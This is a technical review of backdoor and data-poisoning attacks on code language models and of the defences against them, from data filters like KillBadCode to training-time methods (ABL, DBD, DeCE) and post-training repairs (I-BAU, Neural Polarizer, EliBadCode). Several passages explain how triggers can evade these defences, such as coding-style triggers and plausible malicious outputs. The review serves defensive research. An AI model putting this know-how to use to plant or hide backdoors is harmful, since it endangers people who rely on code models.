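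KillBadCode depends heavily on how it splits code into tokens. When Sun and colleagues replaced CodeLlama's tokeniser with CodeBERT's, average recall on defect detection fell from 100% to 8%. They attribute the drop to CodeBERT's coarser splitting, which can hide a short fragment inside a longer token. The choice of clean snippets mattered much less. Taking them from a different Java collection raised the false positive rate on clone detection from 2.5% to 3.8% and left recall at 100%.

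### Why the small model detects better

Sun and colleagues ran the method with three different language models on defect detection data poisoned with `rb`. The more powerful models were worse at finding triggers, even though they predict code better.

| Model | Recall | FPR | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram | 100% | 3.8% | 20 minutes |
| CodeBERT | 59.9% | 65.2% | 6 hours 33 minutes |
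| CodeLlama | 100% | 92.9% | 21 hours 18 minutes |

CodeLlama's perfect recall means little, since it flagged nearly everything.

The 4-gram model works because its training data and context are so limited. It was trained on only a few thousand clean snippets, which do not contain `rb`, so it gives that fragment a very low probability. The fragment is also part of the context for the next three tokens and makes their predictions worse, so deleting it improves up to four predictions at once. CodeBERT and CodeLlama use the whole snippet as context, so one odd token hardly changes their predictions for the rest.

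The average scores fit this explanation. With the 4-gram model, `rb` scored 0.0490, more than 12 times as much as the next-highest token. With CodeBERT, it scored 0.0009, less than harmless tokens such as `Context` and `Map`. The large models are also slow because the method needs a new calculation for every token it deletes, and each calculation takes far more computation in a large network than in a table of counts.

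### Attackers who know about the filter

Sun and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to evade KillBadCode. The first, based on a text attack called MixUp, uses CodeBERT to find a word that suits the context and blends it with the hidden trigger `rb`. The second tries combinations of trigger fragment and variable name and picks the one with the lowest perplexity. Average recall fell only slightly, to 96.5% for the first attack and 94.9% for the second, with false positive rates of 5.4% and 7.1%.

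These attacks were probably weaker than they could have been. Both used CodeBERT to make the trigger look natural, but KillBadCode scores code with a 4-gram model, and `rb` barely changes CodeBERT's output. An attacker could train a similar 4-gram model on public code and choose triggers that it predicts well. The tests also left out AFRAIDOOR, whose varied variable names could spread the falls in cross-entropy over many tokens, the case that summing handles worst.

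An attacker could also use an ordinary token. The researchers tried `get`, which appears in 61% of the Python snippets in their code search data. It hardly changed the perplexity, but it worked poorly as a trigger because the model had seen it with too many different outputs. Rare single tokens therefore make more effective triggers but are easier to detect.

Triggers written by a language model to suit the surrounding code are harder to filter. Yuan and colleagues tested their extended filter on such triggers in Devign and got a recall of 94.2% and a false positive rate of 23.5%. At a 1% poisoning rate, the filter would leave about 13 poisoned functions in the data and discard about 5,090 clean ones.

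### Triggers made of coding style

A trigger can consist entirely of common tokens. In the attack that Ye and colleagues published in December 2025, the trigger is an uncommon but legitimate way of writing ordinary code, such as `i = i + 1` instead of `i++`, or a `for` loop with an empty header and its exit condition inside the body. The program works as before. The researchers chose constructions that appear in less than 10% of public code. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack had an ASR above 93% on all four tasks where they tested CodeBERT.

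They measured how well four filters detected these triggers in CodeT5 and the 3-billion-parameter version of StarCoder, at a 10% poisoning rate. Two of the filters were activation clustering and spectral signatures. The others were BadActs, which looks for activations outside the range seen on clean data, and DAN, which measures how far an example lies from clean ones in the model's intermediate layers. For comparison, they also ran the filters on three attacks with inserted triggers: AFRAIDOOR, a name fragment and dead code.

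| Model | Filter | Recall, inserted triggers | Recall, style triggers | FPR, style triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | Activation clustering | 40–99% | 16% | 23% |
| CodeT5 | Spectral signatures | 44–82% | 19% | 4% |
| CodeT5 | BadActs | 34–67% | 17% | 4% |
| CodeT5 | DAN | 58–73% | 21% | 4% |
| StarCoder | Activation clustering | 77–100% | 48% | 26% |
| StarCoder | Spectral signatures | 23–44% | 30% | 3% |
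| StarCoder | BadActs | 45–62% | 2% | 5% |
| StarCoder | DAN | 45–62% | 3% | 5% |

Average recall for style triggers was 18% on CodeT5 and 21% on StarCoder, compared with 52% to 66% for inserted triggers. On StarCoder, BadActs and DAN flagged a smaller share of the poisoned examples than of the clean ones, so random deletion would have done better. Spectral signatures, however, caught 30% of the style triggers on StarCoder but only 23% of the dead code.

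People also found style triggers harder to spot than dead code. Two groups of ten participants with computing backgrounds looked for poisoned snippets, and each group decided by majority vote. The groups found 92% and 100% of the dead code but only 42% and 50% of the style triggers.

None of the four filters reads the code the way KillBadCode does, and Ye and colleagues did not test KillBadCode. They argue that it would miss a style trigger, because each of the trigger's short token sequences is plausible. They say the same about dead code, but there the argument is wrong, because KillBadCode caught all the dead code in Sun and colleagues' tests.

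The argument is stronger for style triggers. Even if a 4-gram model gave the sequence `for (;;)` a low probability, KillBadCode would attribute any fall in cross-entropy to single tokens such as the semicolon, and deleting every function that contains a semicolon would leave almost no C code. A filter of this kind would have to add up scores for whole constructions instead.

A similar attack works on models that write code. In *Poison with Style*, the trigger is a formatting style that developers already use. When that style appeared, the poisoned models wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time.

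### Forcing all code into one style

Normalisation rewrites every example in a standard form before training, so the defender doesn't have to search for the trigger. Renaming variables consistently removes triggers hidden in names. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can find and remove dead code. The defender can also counter style triggers by writing each construction in only one way.

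Ye and colleagues tested this on CodeBERT and Devign, using a `for` loop with an empty header as the trigger. The table gives results for poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

| Style imposed on all code | Effect on the attack | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86%, 89%, 94% | 62.9%, 62.1%, 62.9% |
| `for` loops that omit only the condition from the header | Blocks it | 5%, 7%, 9% | 63.5%, 63.5%, 63.4% |
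| `while` loops | Misses it | 86%, 89%, 94% | 62.9%, 62.0%, 62.8% |
| The trigger's own style | Strengthens it | 97%, 99%, 100% | 62.5%, 61.8%, 61.2% |

When normalisation blocked the attack, accuracy rose almost to the 63.6% reached by a model trained on clean data. Normalisation leaves the attacker's false labels in the training data as noise, but they did little visible harm here, even at a 10% poisoning rate. Imposing the trigger's own style lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

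Two of these results are puzzling. Turning every `for` loop into a `while` loop should remove a trigger that is a `for` loop, so the conversion tool presumably skipped loops with empty headers. It is also unclear why imposing the trigger's style should strengthen the attack. Ye and colleagues say that this multiplies the triggers, but a pattern that appears in all the code does not help a model predict the label. In their own experiment with naming styles, average ASR fell below 50% once the pattern appeared in 60% of the clean examples.

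A defender can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong style by always imposing the most common form. This is unlikely to spread the trigger, because these attacks need rare patterns. Covering every construction an attacker might use is difficult. The researchers list 25 patterns for C, C++ and Java and mention others they did not test, such as recursion where most programmers would write a loop.

An attacker can also combine two patterns. One such trigger joined the empty loop header with `++i` in place of `i++`, and had an average ASR of 81% over the three poisoning rates. The ASR was still 80% when the test inputs kept only the loop, but fell to 27% when they kept only the increment. Normalising increments alone would therefore barely weaken this attack.

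### Rewriting code with language models

A language model can standardise code without a list of patterns. Ye and colleagues had ten models rewrite 100 poisoned examples from each attack and counted how often the trigger was gone. On average, rewriting disrupted 99% of the dead code, 95% of the name fragments and 97% of AFRAIDOOR's triggers. AFRAIDOOR varies the names it uses as triggers, but a model that renames everything can still remove them.

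For style triggers, the average was 63%. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did best, at 77%, and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion did worst, at 48%, although the paper's text describes the Qwen model as the most effective, which contradicts its own figures. Larger models did not always do better. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better, especially with instructions that name the constructions to standardise.

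A disruption rate of 63% may not be enough to stop the attack. If an attacker poisons 5% of a dataset, rewriting would leave working triggers in about 1.8% of the dataset. Ye and colleagues' attack had an ASR of 70% on defect detection with only 1% of the data poisoned.

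## Changing the training procedure

If a filter misses poisoned examples, a model trained on them in the ordinary way may still learn the trigger. Some defences therefore change the training procedure. Several use the fact that a model often fits poisoned examples at a different speed from clean ones.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured this on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 10% of the images with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images. The loss fell faster on poisoned images for all nine attacks, and for six it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). Wu and colleagues found an exception in BadNets, an attack that stamps a small patch on each image. The loss on its poisoned training images was no lower than on clean ones, although the trigger still worked on the trained model. They suspect that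 random cropping during training removed the patch from some images, so the model had no trigger to associate with their false labels.

### Anti-backdoor learning

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) uses the difference in speed to find some of the poisoned examples and then trains the model to get them wrong. Li and colleagues divide a run of 100 epochs as follows:

1. For 20 epochs, train on all the data with the loss sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ, where ℓ is an example's ordinary loss and γ is 0.5. Above 0.5, training lowers the loss as usual. Below 0.5 the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean examples hover around the threshold, while poisoned ones fall fast enough to slip past it.
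2. Flag the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. For 60 epochs, train normally on all the data to recover clean accuracy.
4. For 20 epochs, minimise the average loss on the unflagged examples minus the average loss on the flagged ones.

Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the threshold in the first step raised the share of flagged images that were poisoned from 26% to 100%.

The last step lets ABL work with a recall too low for a filter. At 10% poisoning, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 poisoned images and ABL flags at most 500 of them. When Li and colleagues deleted the flagged images and retrained from scratch, the ASR stayed at 100%, because 4,500 poisoned images remained. ABL lowered it to 3%. All the poisoned images share a trigger and a target label, so breaking the link between trigger and label on a few images also removes it for the rest.

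Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL lowered the average ASR from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy was 84.8%, about a point higher than without a defence but four points below the 89.1% of a model trained on clean data. An attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image still had an ASR of 16% to 25% on the three image datasets, perhaps because clean images can contain similar patterns. Finding the poisoned images added about four minutes to a 40-minute run. ABL flags 1% of the data even when none of it is poisoned, which lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by 0.7 points.

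ABL depends on flagging the right 1% of training images. Wu and colleagues tested it on a label-consistent attack, which adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. At a 10% poisoning rate, all 500 flagged images were poisoned, but at 5% all 500 were clean, so ABL unlearned clean images and left the backdoor in place. They attribute the difference to a wider gap in loss at higher poisoning rates. The 10% case is also rather artificial, because the attacker must alter all 5,000 images in the CIFAR-10 target class. Li and colleagues, using a different network, had reduced the ASR of a similar attack to zero at a poisoning rate of only 1%. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the network and the training settings.

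ABL also fails under very heavy poisoning. With 70% of the data poisoned, two of four attacks kept an ASR above 60%. However, a developer would probably notice a problem with such a dataset.

### Decoupled training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's features and its final classification together, so the network can build a feature for the trigger and tie it to the attacker's label. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, separate the two. Their method, DBD, has three phases on CIFAR-10:

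1. **Features, 100 epochs.** The network learns from images without labels, using a self-supervised method called SimCLR. It makes two distorted copies of each image by cropping, recolouring and blurring, and trains the network to represent the copies alike and other images differently. A picture of a cat with a trigger ends up near other cats, whatever its label.
2. **Split, 10 epochs.** The defender freezes these features and trains only the final layers, on all the labelled images. A triggered cat with the label "airplane" now looks like an ordinary labelling mistake and has a high loss. The defender keeps the labels of the half of the data with the lowest loss.
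3. **Fine-tuning, 190 epochs.** The whole network trains on the credible half with labels and on the other half without them, using its own guesses in their place. The defender repeats the split after every epoch.

ABL treats the examples with the lowest loss as suspect, whereas DBD treats those with the highest loss as suspect. The difference arises because DBD freezes the network's features. If none of them represents the trigger, the network cannot use it to predict the attacker's label, so the loss on poisoned examples stays high.

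These phases add up to 300 epochs, against 200 for ordinary training, and most of the epochs take more computation. Huang and colleagues put the computation for the first phase at about four times that of standard training, the second at 60% and the third at twice. If those ratios apply per epoch, DBD needs about 3.9 times the computation of an ordinary run on CIFAR-10, and about 6.3 times on their subset of ImageNet, where ordinary training takes only 90 epochs.

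DBD kept ASR below 2% in all the main tests. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.0 to 5.2 points. The paper's text gives a loss of under two points for attacks that change labels, but its results include losses of 2.5 and 3.1. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy changed by about a point or less. The first phase is essential, because ASR stayed above 98% when the features came from ordinary supervised training. The third phase mainly restores accuracy, which was about 82% after the second.

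Huang and colleagues also compared DBD's split with two data-level filters. The half that DBD classed as credible, 25,000 images, contained between 6 and 38 poisoned ones. Spectral signatures left more than 1,100 poisoned images even at the stricter of two settings, and the retrained models had an ASR of about 99% or more. Activation clustering removed all the poison for two of the four attacks, but accuracy fell by 9 points in one case and 17 in the other. A ten-class model would lose roughly 9 points if one class disappeared from its training data, and the number of images removed fits that explanation. DBD, the model-level defence, lost less clean accuracy against the same two attacks, about 2.5 and 2 points.

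If the defender keeps too many labels, poisoned examples enter the credible set and the third phase recreates the backdoor. Huang and colleagues also tried optimising the trigger so that poisoned images stay close together in the self-supervised feature space. This attack reached an ASR of only 1%, probably because the attacker had optimised the trigger on one trained network and the defender trained another.

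Adapting DBD to code would be hard. Cropping and blurring damage many image triggers without changing what the picture shows. The equivalents for code are renaming and restructuring, which can miss a trigger just as normalisation can. Code generation also has no separate label to hide, because the malicious program is the text that the model must learn to write.

### Trapping the backdoor in a replaceable part

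*Trap and Replace* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2022) lets an image classifier learn the backdoor but tries to confine it to a few layers that the defender can replace. The method divides the classifier into a large stem and a small classification head. During training, a second head has to reconstruct the original image from the stem's output. This forces the stem to preserve visual detail, so the shortcut from trigger to label forms mostly in the classification head. The defender then resets that head and retrains it on a trusted clean set, with the stem frozen.

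With 2,500 trusted images on CIFAR-10, the method lowered average ASR from 98% to 4.8% and clean accuracy from 88.5% to 82.9%. The results depend heavily on the size of the head, which is three layers by default. Replacing only the last layer left ASR at 96% or higher in four attacks. Replacing the last five layers removed most of the backdoor, but accuracy dropped to 73–77% because the trusted set was too small to retrain them well. On a traffic-sign dataset, the method brought ASR below 1% for two attacks against which ABL had left it at 67% and 100%. Unlike ABL and DBD, it needs clean data as well as the suspect dataset.

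### DeCE, a loss function for code models

DeCE (deceptive cross-entropy) needs no extra phases or trusted data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues designed it after recording how five code models learned from poisoned data (*Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, 2024). The ASR stayed low at first and then jumped, reaching nearly 90% by the third of 20 epochs in one test, while BLEU on clean inputs remained fairly flat. They call this "early learning", in which the model learns the main patterns in the data first and overfits to the trigger later.

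Measured in epochs, this result looks like the opposite of what Li and colleagues saw in images, but the code models saw far fewer poisoned examples per epoch. Lyra, the dataset in that test, has 1,600 training examples, so at a 5% poisoning rate a model sees 80 poisoned examples per epoch, or 240 by the end of the third. The image classifiers saw 5,000 per epoch. Measured by the number of poisoned examples seen, the code models learned the trigger quickly too. General pre-training on code had also given them a head start on the clean task over a classifier trained from scratch.

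A defender who wants to use ABL on code cannot assume that the poisoned examples have the lowest loss early in fine-tuning. Some fine-tuning runs are also too short for 20 epochs of isolation. Yang, Zhou and colleagues, for example, train for only two epochs on Bugs2Fix, a collection of buggy Java functions and their repairs.

#### The formula

A code model writes one token at a time and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability p. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is −log p for the token in the training example. DeCE changes both the target and the prediction:

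y′ = (1 − ε) × y + ε/V

p′ = α^epoch × p + (1 − α^epoch) × y′

loss = −(1/T) × Σ y′ log p′

Here y is 1 for the token in the training example and 0 for every other token, V is the size of the vocabulary and T is the length of the output. The sum runs over all positions and all tokens. The first line is label smoothing, which moves a small share ε of the target to the other tokens. The second blends the target into the model's prediction, so the loss is computed as if the model were closer to the answer than it is. The target's share of the blend grows with each epoch because α is slightly below 1.

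Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.001. With α = 0.99 and no smoothing, the blended probability in the fifth epoch is 0.05, which lowers the token's loss from 6.9 to 3.0.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues explain the protection through gradients, which determine how far each example moves the weights. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to p, the probability the model assigns to the target output, is −1/p, so its size grows without limit as p approaches zero. A clean model assigns a very low probability to the target output of a poisoned example, so that example produces a very large gradient. DeCE limits the size of this gradient to α^epoch/(1 − α^epoch). With α = 0.99, the limit is 99 in the first epoch, 19 in the fifth and 4.5 in the twentieth.

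This explanation is incomplete because a network does not set p directly. It produces a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For cross-entropy, the gradient on the labelled token's score has size 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. DeCE instead changes which tokens have a strong influence. The table gives the size of the gradient on the labelled token's score with α = 0.99 and no smoothing.

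| Probability of the labelled token | Cross-entropy | DeCE, epoch 1 | DeCE, epoch 5 | DeCE, epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.817 | 0.594 | 0.279 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.453 | 0.346 |
| 90% | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.080 |

By the fifth epoch, a token to which the model assigns almost zero probability has about a fiftieth of its usual influence on training, while a token at 50% keeps nine-tenths. The model therefore learns little from an example with an unexpected infinite loop in its output, but it also learns little from rare, correct tokens, because the loss treats both the same way.

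The setting α controls how fast the blend grows. Raising it towards 1 brings DeCE closer to cross-entropy, which increased both BLEU and ASR in the experiments. The smoothing setting ε had little effect on ASR, but BLEU fell when ε was too large and dropped to zero without smoothing. Yang, Zhou and colleagues attribute this collapse to vanishing gradients, but the table does not show why BLEU fell all the way to zero, so a numerical problem may have contributed. They recommend an α between 0.985 and 0.995 and an ε of 0.05 or 0.1.

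The exponent counts epochs, so the same α protects a short run less than a long one. After two epochs on Bugs2Fix, α^epoch is still 0.98. A run that passes over its data only once, as large-scale pre-training often does, would hardly benefit from the growing blend.

#### Results

The main experiments cover two tasks. In code generation, the models wrote Python or Java with embedded database queries, on the Lyra and Pisces datasets. The attacker wanted a query that accepts any password. In code repair, on Bugs2Fix, the attacker wanted an infinite loop in the repaired function. For generation, the trigger was either the tag `bb`, inserted once or three times into the description, or a fixed sentence structure. For repair, it was a function name, dead code or AFRAIDOOR's adaptive variable names. The poisoning rate was 5% for generation and 1% for repair.

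This gives 45 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. With DeCE, ASR was 0% in 43 of them and 0.05% in the other two. Without a defence, it was above 85% in most, though some attacks on the two smallest models barely worked. For instance, the single `bb` tag had an ASR of only 4% against GraphCodeBERT on Pisces.

Each cell in the next table gives BLEU on clean inputs for a model trained on clean data, a poisoned model without a defence and a poisoned model with DeCE, in that order. The last two figures are averages over three triggers.

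| Model | Lyra | Pisces | Bugs2Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 60.6 / 56.2 / 56.9 | 53.6 / 54.2 / 53.6 | 72.2 / 72.3 / 72.2 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 63.0 / 57.4 / 59.7 | 57.5 / 49.7 / 51.4 | 72.5 / 72.5 / 72.3 |
| CodeGen | 73.9 / 74.9 / 73.6 | 63.3 / 63.3 / 62.2 | 69.3 / 69.4 / 69.5 |
| CodeT5 | 75.3 / 73.8 / 71.4 | 63.4 / 63.3 / 63.0 | 71.5 / 71.4 / 72.3 |
| CodeT5+ | 76.1 / 73.7 / 75.0 | 64.0 / 63.4 / 63.6 | 69.5 / 69.4 / 71.5 |

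On average, DeCE scored 0.2 points higher than no defence and 1.2 points lower than training on clean data. Its worst results were on the two small datasets. In one test on Lyra, CodeT5's CodeBLEU score fell 6.5 points, from 80.1 to 73.6.

Differences of a few points may be noise, since the researchers report results for only one random seed, and Lyra and Pisces have only 200 test examples each. Without any defence, CodeBERT's BLEU on Lyra was 59.0 with 1% of the data poisoned by the single `bb` tag, 45.4 with 2% and 55.8 with 5%, a pattern that poisoning alone is unlikely to explain.

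DeCE also worked on three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, CodeGeeX, CodeLlama and DeepSeekCoder. On Lyra, it lowered their ASR from at least 90% to zero, and their BLEU scores were within about two points of the clean models' scores and usually higher. A further experiment used CodeHarmony, which has 15,800 training examples, and measured how often the generated programs passed their tests. On HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, CodeLlama solved 32.9% of the problems after clean training, 26.8% after poisoning and 31.7% with DeCE. Across three models and three test sets, ASR with DeCE was at most 2.8%. The paper gives the poisoning rate for this experiment as 1%, 5% and 10% in different places, so the strength of the attack is unclear.

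Results were similar at a 1% poisoning rate on two classification tasks: detecting badly designed code and detecting comments in which developers admit to taking shortcuts. ASR fell to zero, and accuracy stayed within a point of the clean models' scores.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues report no running times. The formula adds a few operations per token and no extra passes through the network, so the overhead should be small. Trying several values of α and ε would take more computing time, because each trial needs its own training run.

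#### Attacks that DeCE might miss

DeCE has the most effect on outputs that a clean model would almost never produce, and the main attacks used such outputs as their targets. An attacker could choose a more plausible output, such as a slightly wrong comparison or an outdated encryption function. If the model already gave that token a probability of 10%, the token would keep two-thirds of its usual influence under DeCE in the fifth epoch. Weak classifiers are vulnerable for the same reason. A defect detector that is right 61% of the time often gives the wrong label a fairly high probability, so a false "non-defective" label would not stand out.

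The researchers did not test an attack designed to get round DeCE. They suggest that an attacker could poison more of the data so that the model learns the trigger early, at the risk of being noticed.

### Choosing settings for an unknown attack

All four methods require control over training, which customers of a closed service lack. Yet the DeCE paper, including its journal version of January 2026, presents these customers as potential victims in its introduction. To use DeCE themselves, they would have to train an open model instead.

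Each method also has settings that determine whether it works: the loss threshold and flagged share in ABL, the share of labels kept in DBD, the size of the head in *Trap and Replace*, and α in DeCE. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR and has to choose these settings by clean performance alone, which can lead to the wrong choice. In DeCE, a higher α improves the BLEU score but weakens the defence, so a developer who tuned for BLEU alone would tend to remove the protection.

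Fixed defaults avoid some of this problem. Li and colleagues used the same ABL settings in their main experiments, and Huang and colleagues kept half the labels in all of theirs. But *Trap and Replace* describes ABL as needing careful tuning, and the researchers who reported ABL's failures on traffic signs were running it as a rival method. A defender could also plant a harmless trigger in a copy of the data and adjust the settings until the model no longer learned it. This would test the defence against only that trigger, so an attacker with a subtler trigger or more plausible output could still succeed.

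## Repairing a model after training

Someone who downloads a finished model cannot filter its training data or change the training procedure, but can still edit the weights or add new ones. Most repairs need full access to the model and a trusted set of clean examples, but not the trigger or the attacker's target, which the defender rarely knows. Some repairs use only clean examples, while others first search the model for a pattern that behaves like a trigger, then train the model to ignore it.

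### Repairs that use only clean examples

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on the clean set, which may remove the backdoor as the weights shift. But clean examples do not contain the trigger, so the model's errors on them are unrelated to the backdoor, and fine-tuning does not specifically target the weights that respond to the trigger.

When Sun and colleagues tested EliBadCode, they measured the effect of fine-tuning backdoored versions of CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder on clean data equal to 10% of the training set. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 92–99% on defect detection and 96–98% on clone detection. On code search, the average normalised rank (ANR) rose from about 10% to 15–16%, still far from the 50% that would mean the trigger had no effect. Accuracy on defect detection rose slightly in every case, so a defender who checked only clean performance would wrongly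 think the repair had worked.

Fine-pruning, which Kang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2018, deletes neurons and then fine-tunes the model. The defender runs the clean set through the model, records how strongly each neuron in a late layer responds, and removes those that respond least. A neuron that barely responds to clean inputs may detect the trigger. Fine-tuning then restores some of the accuracy lost in pruning. The method fails when the backdoor relies on neurons that clean inputs also activate, and an attacker can train the model to have such a backdoor.

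Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang introduced in 2021, looks for sensitive neurons instead of silent ones. It scales each neuron's weights up or down by a limited amount, in whatever combination most increases the loss on clean data. In a backdoored model, these changes tend to set off the backdoor even without a trigger, and clean inputs start to land in the attacker's class. The defender gives every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and trains only the masks. Leaving out a similar term for the biases, the objective is

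min over m of [α × L(m) + (1 − α) × max over δ of L(m + δ)],

where L is the loss on the clean set, δ is the worst set of small changes and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term protects clean accuracy. The second lowers the masks of neurons that do damage when disturbed, and the defender deletes those whose masks fall below a threshold. If the threshold is too low, part of the backdoor survives, and if it is too high, the model loses useful neurons.

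Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the backdoored model. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on the clean set. The other copy, the student, then trains on the same clean images to predict the right labels and to match the teacher's attention maps at several layers. An attention map combines the activations of all the channels in a layer and shows which parts of the image the layer responds to. Because the teacher comes from ordinary fine-tuning, it may still respond to the trigger.

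### I-BAU: unlearning the worst pattern

None of these repairs looks for the trigger itself. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combined the search for a trigger and its removal in a single problem. Their method, I-BAU, looks for weights θ* that solve

θ* = argmin over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) × Σ L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i).

Here x_1 to x_n are the clean images, y_i is the correct label of x_i, f_θ is the model, and δ is a pattern the defender adds to every image. The inner maximisation finds the pattern of size at most C that causes the most errors. The outer minimisation changes the weights so that the model gives the correct labels even with that pattern present.

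The formula resembles adversarial training, which protects models against small changes to their inputs, but I-BAU uses the same δ for all images instead of finding a different one for each, because a backdoor trigger works on many images. The defender also does not need to know the attacker's target, since I-BAU maximises the loss on the correct label rather than pushing the model towards a particular wrong one.

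An obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate between finding a pattern and training against it. Zeng and colleagues found this unstable: over 20 runs, the ASR fell slowly and erratically and differed widely between runs. Part of the trouble is that the worst pattern depends on the weights, so each update changes the pattern that the next one should defend against. I-BAU includes this dependence in the gradient. If H is the average loss in the formula, the gradient is

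∇_θ H + (∇_θ δ)ᵀ ∇_δ H.

The first term is the direct effect of changing the weights, and the second is the indirect effect through the resulting change in the worst pattern. Calculating ∇_θ δ exactly would take far too much computation, so I-BAU approximates it from the curvature of the loss around the current pattern.

Zeng and colleagues compared I-BAU with several earlier repairs, including Neural Cleanse, which searches for a trigger for each class and then trains the model to ignore it. They poisoned 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave the defender 5,000 clean ones. The table shows their results averaged over seven attacks with a single target class.

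| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 99.6% |
| Fine-pruning | 82.0% | 84.9% |
| NAD | 64.3% | 15.4% |
| Neural Cleanse | 82.4% | 17.2% |
| I-BAU | 83.3% | 10.5% |

Fine-pruning worked against only one attack, which used a smooth pattern spread over the whole image. NAD removed most of the backdoors but damaged the model much more. On a traffic-sign dataset, it lowered accuracy from about 98% to between 10% and 48%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to NAD's default image processing, which randomly flips images and so can change a sign's meaning.

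I-BAU also needed fewer clean images. With 100, it lowered the ASR of one attack from almost 100% to 4%, while fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse left it at 98% or more. However, I-BAU reduced clean accuracy by 8 points with 100 images, from 84.9% to 76.9%, compared with 2.7 points with 2,500 images.

The CIFAR-10 comparison makes I-BAU look slightly better than it is. Accuracy falls as unlearning continues, and Zeng and colleagues reported the result at the point where I-BAU had lost about as much accuracy as the most effective rival defence. A defender facing an unknown trigger would not have that comparison to help decide when to stop.

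### Adding a layer instead of changing the old ones

A repair can also leave all the original weights unchanged. *Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) inserts one small layer into the backdoored network and trains only that layer. The layer is meant to pass the ordinary features of an image and block those of the trigger, as an optical polariser passes light waves of one orientation and blocks others.

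The new layer is a 1×1 convolution followed by batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step. At each position in the image, the convolution replaces every channel with a weighted sum of all the channels. It starts as an identity function, which passes its input through unchanged. In the last stage of ResNet-18, which has 512 channels, the convolution would have about 262,000 weights, compared with about 11 million in the whole network.

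Training the layer, a procedure called NPD, would be easy if the defender had triggered images. Without them, NPD repeats two steps:

1. For each clean image, take the most likely wrong class as a guess at the attacker's target. Find a small change to the image that pushes the prediction towards that class, and use it in place of the trigger.
2. Update the layer to lower a weighted sum of three losses. The first is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is −log(1 − s), where s is the probability of the guessed target on the altered image, so it grows as the model becomes more confident in that target. The third rewards the correct label on the altered image and penalises the strongest wrong one.

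Unlike I-BAU, NPD finds a separate change for each image. Many of these changes will exploit ordinary weaknesses of the classifier and have little to do with the backdoor, and the guessed class will often differ from the attacker's. The repair therefore works only to the extent that protecting against these changes also protects against the real trigger. A single linear layer also cannot remove a trigger whose features it cannot separate from useful ones. The original weights do not change, so removing the layer restores the backdoored model.

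A later version, *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025), addresses the problem of guessing the target by also giving the added layer the class that the backdoored model predicts. For a triggered input, that prediction is normally the attacker's target, so the layer can learn which features to suppress for each class. However, the defender needs the original model's prediction before filtering can begin.

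### Why code is harder to search than images

I-BAU and NPD both add small numerical changes to an image. A defender searching for an image trigger can start with random noise and repeatedly move every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, which usually makes the pattern a little more effective at each step. Such small changes are impossible with source code because it consists of tokens, and there are no intermediate values between tokens such as `rb` and `get`.

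Gradients still give some information. The model turns each token into a vector, and the gradient shows which way to move that vector. But most points in that direction do not correspond to any token. The nearest real token may be so far away that the gradient no longer predicts its effect, so the defender has to test it on the model.

The defender must also choose the length of a token trigger before searching for it. In an image, the search can shrink a large patch gradually by penalising its size, but a token trigger can only change length by whole tokens. The program must still parse once the trigger is inserted.

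DBS, a defence designed for text classifiers, makes the search smoother by optimising weighted mixtures of tokens. When Sun and colleagues tried it on code models, it removed almost none of the backdoors. For the ten-character trigger `testo_init` in a defect detector, DBS found a string 19 single-character edits away from the original.

### How EliBadCode works

EliBadCode searches over real tokens. It narrows the search by assuming that the attacker hid the trigger in a function or variable name.

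1. **Cut the vocabulary.** Remove every token that could not be part of a legal name in the programming language. CodeBERT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, and Java's rules leave 15,838. For a trigger of five tokens, this lowers the number of combinations from about 3 × 10²³ to 10²¹.
2. **Choose where the trigger goes.** In each clean snippet, replace one name at a time with a placeholder and measure how much the loss changes. Put the trial trigger where the change is smallest.
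3. **Search with gradients.** Start with five random tokens. Use the gradient to list the 64 most promising substitutes at each position. Create 64 new triggers, each with one random substitution from these lists, run them all through the model and keep the best. Repeat this 100 times for each possible target label.
4. **Pick the target.** Compare the labels and look for one that the search could reach unusually easily.
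5. **Reduce the trigger to its effective tokens.** Delete each token in turn and keep those whose removal changes the loss by more than 0.15. The paper calls this "trigger anchoring".
6. **Unlearn it.** Insert the remaining tokens into a fifth of the clean examples and train the model to stop connecting them with the attacker's label. Update only the last layer.

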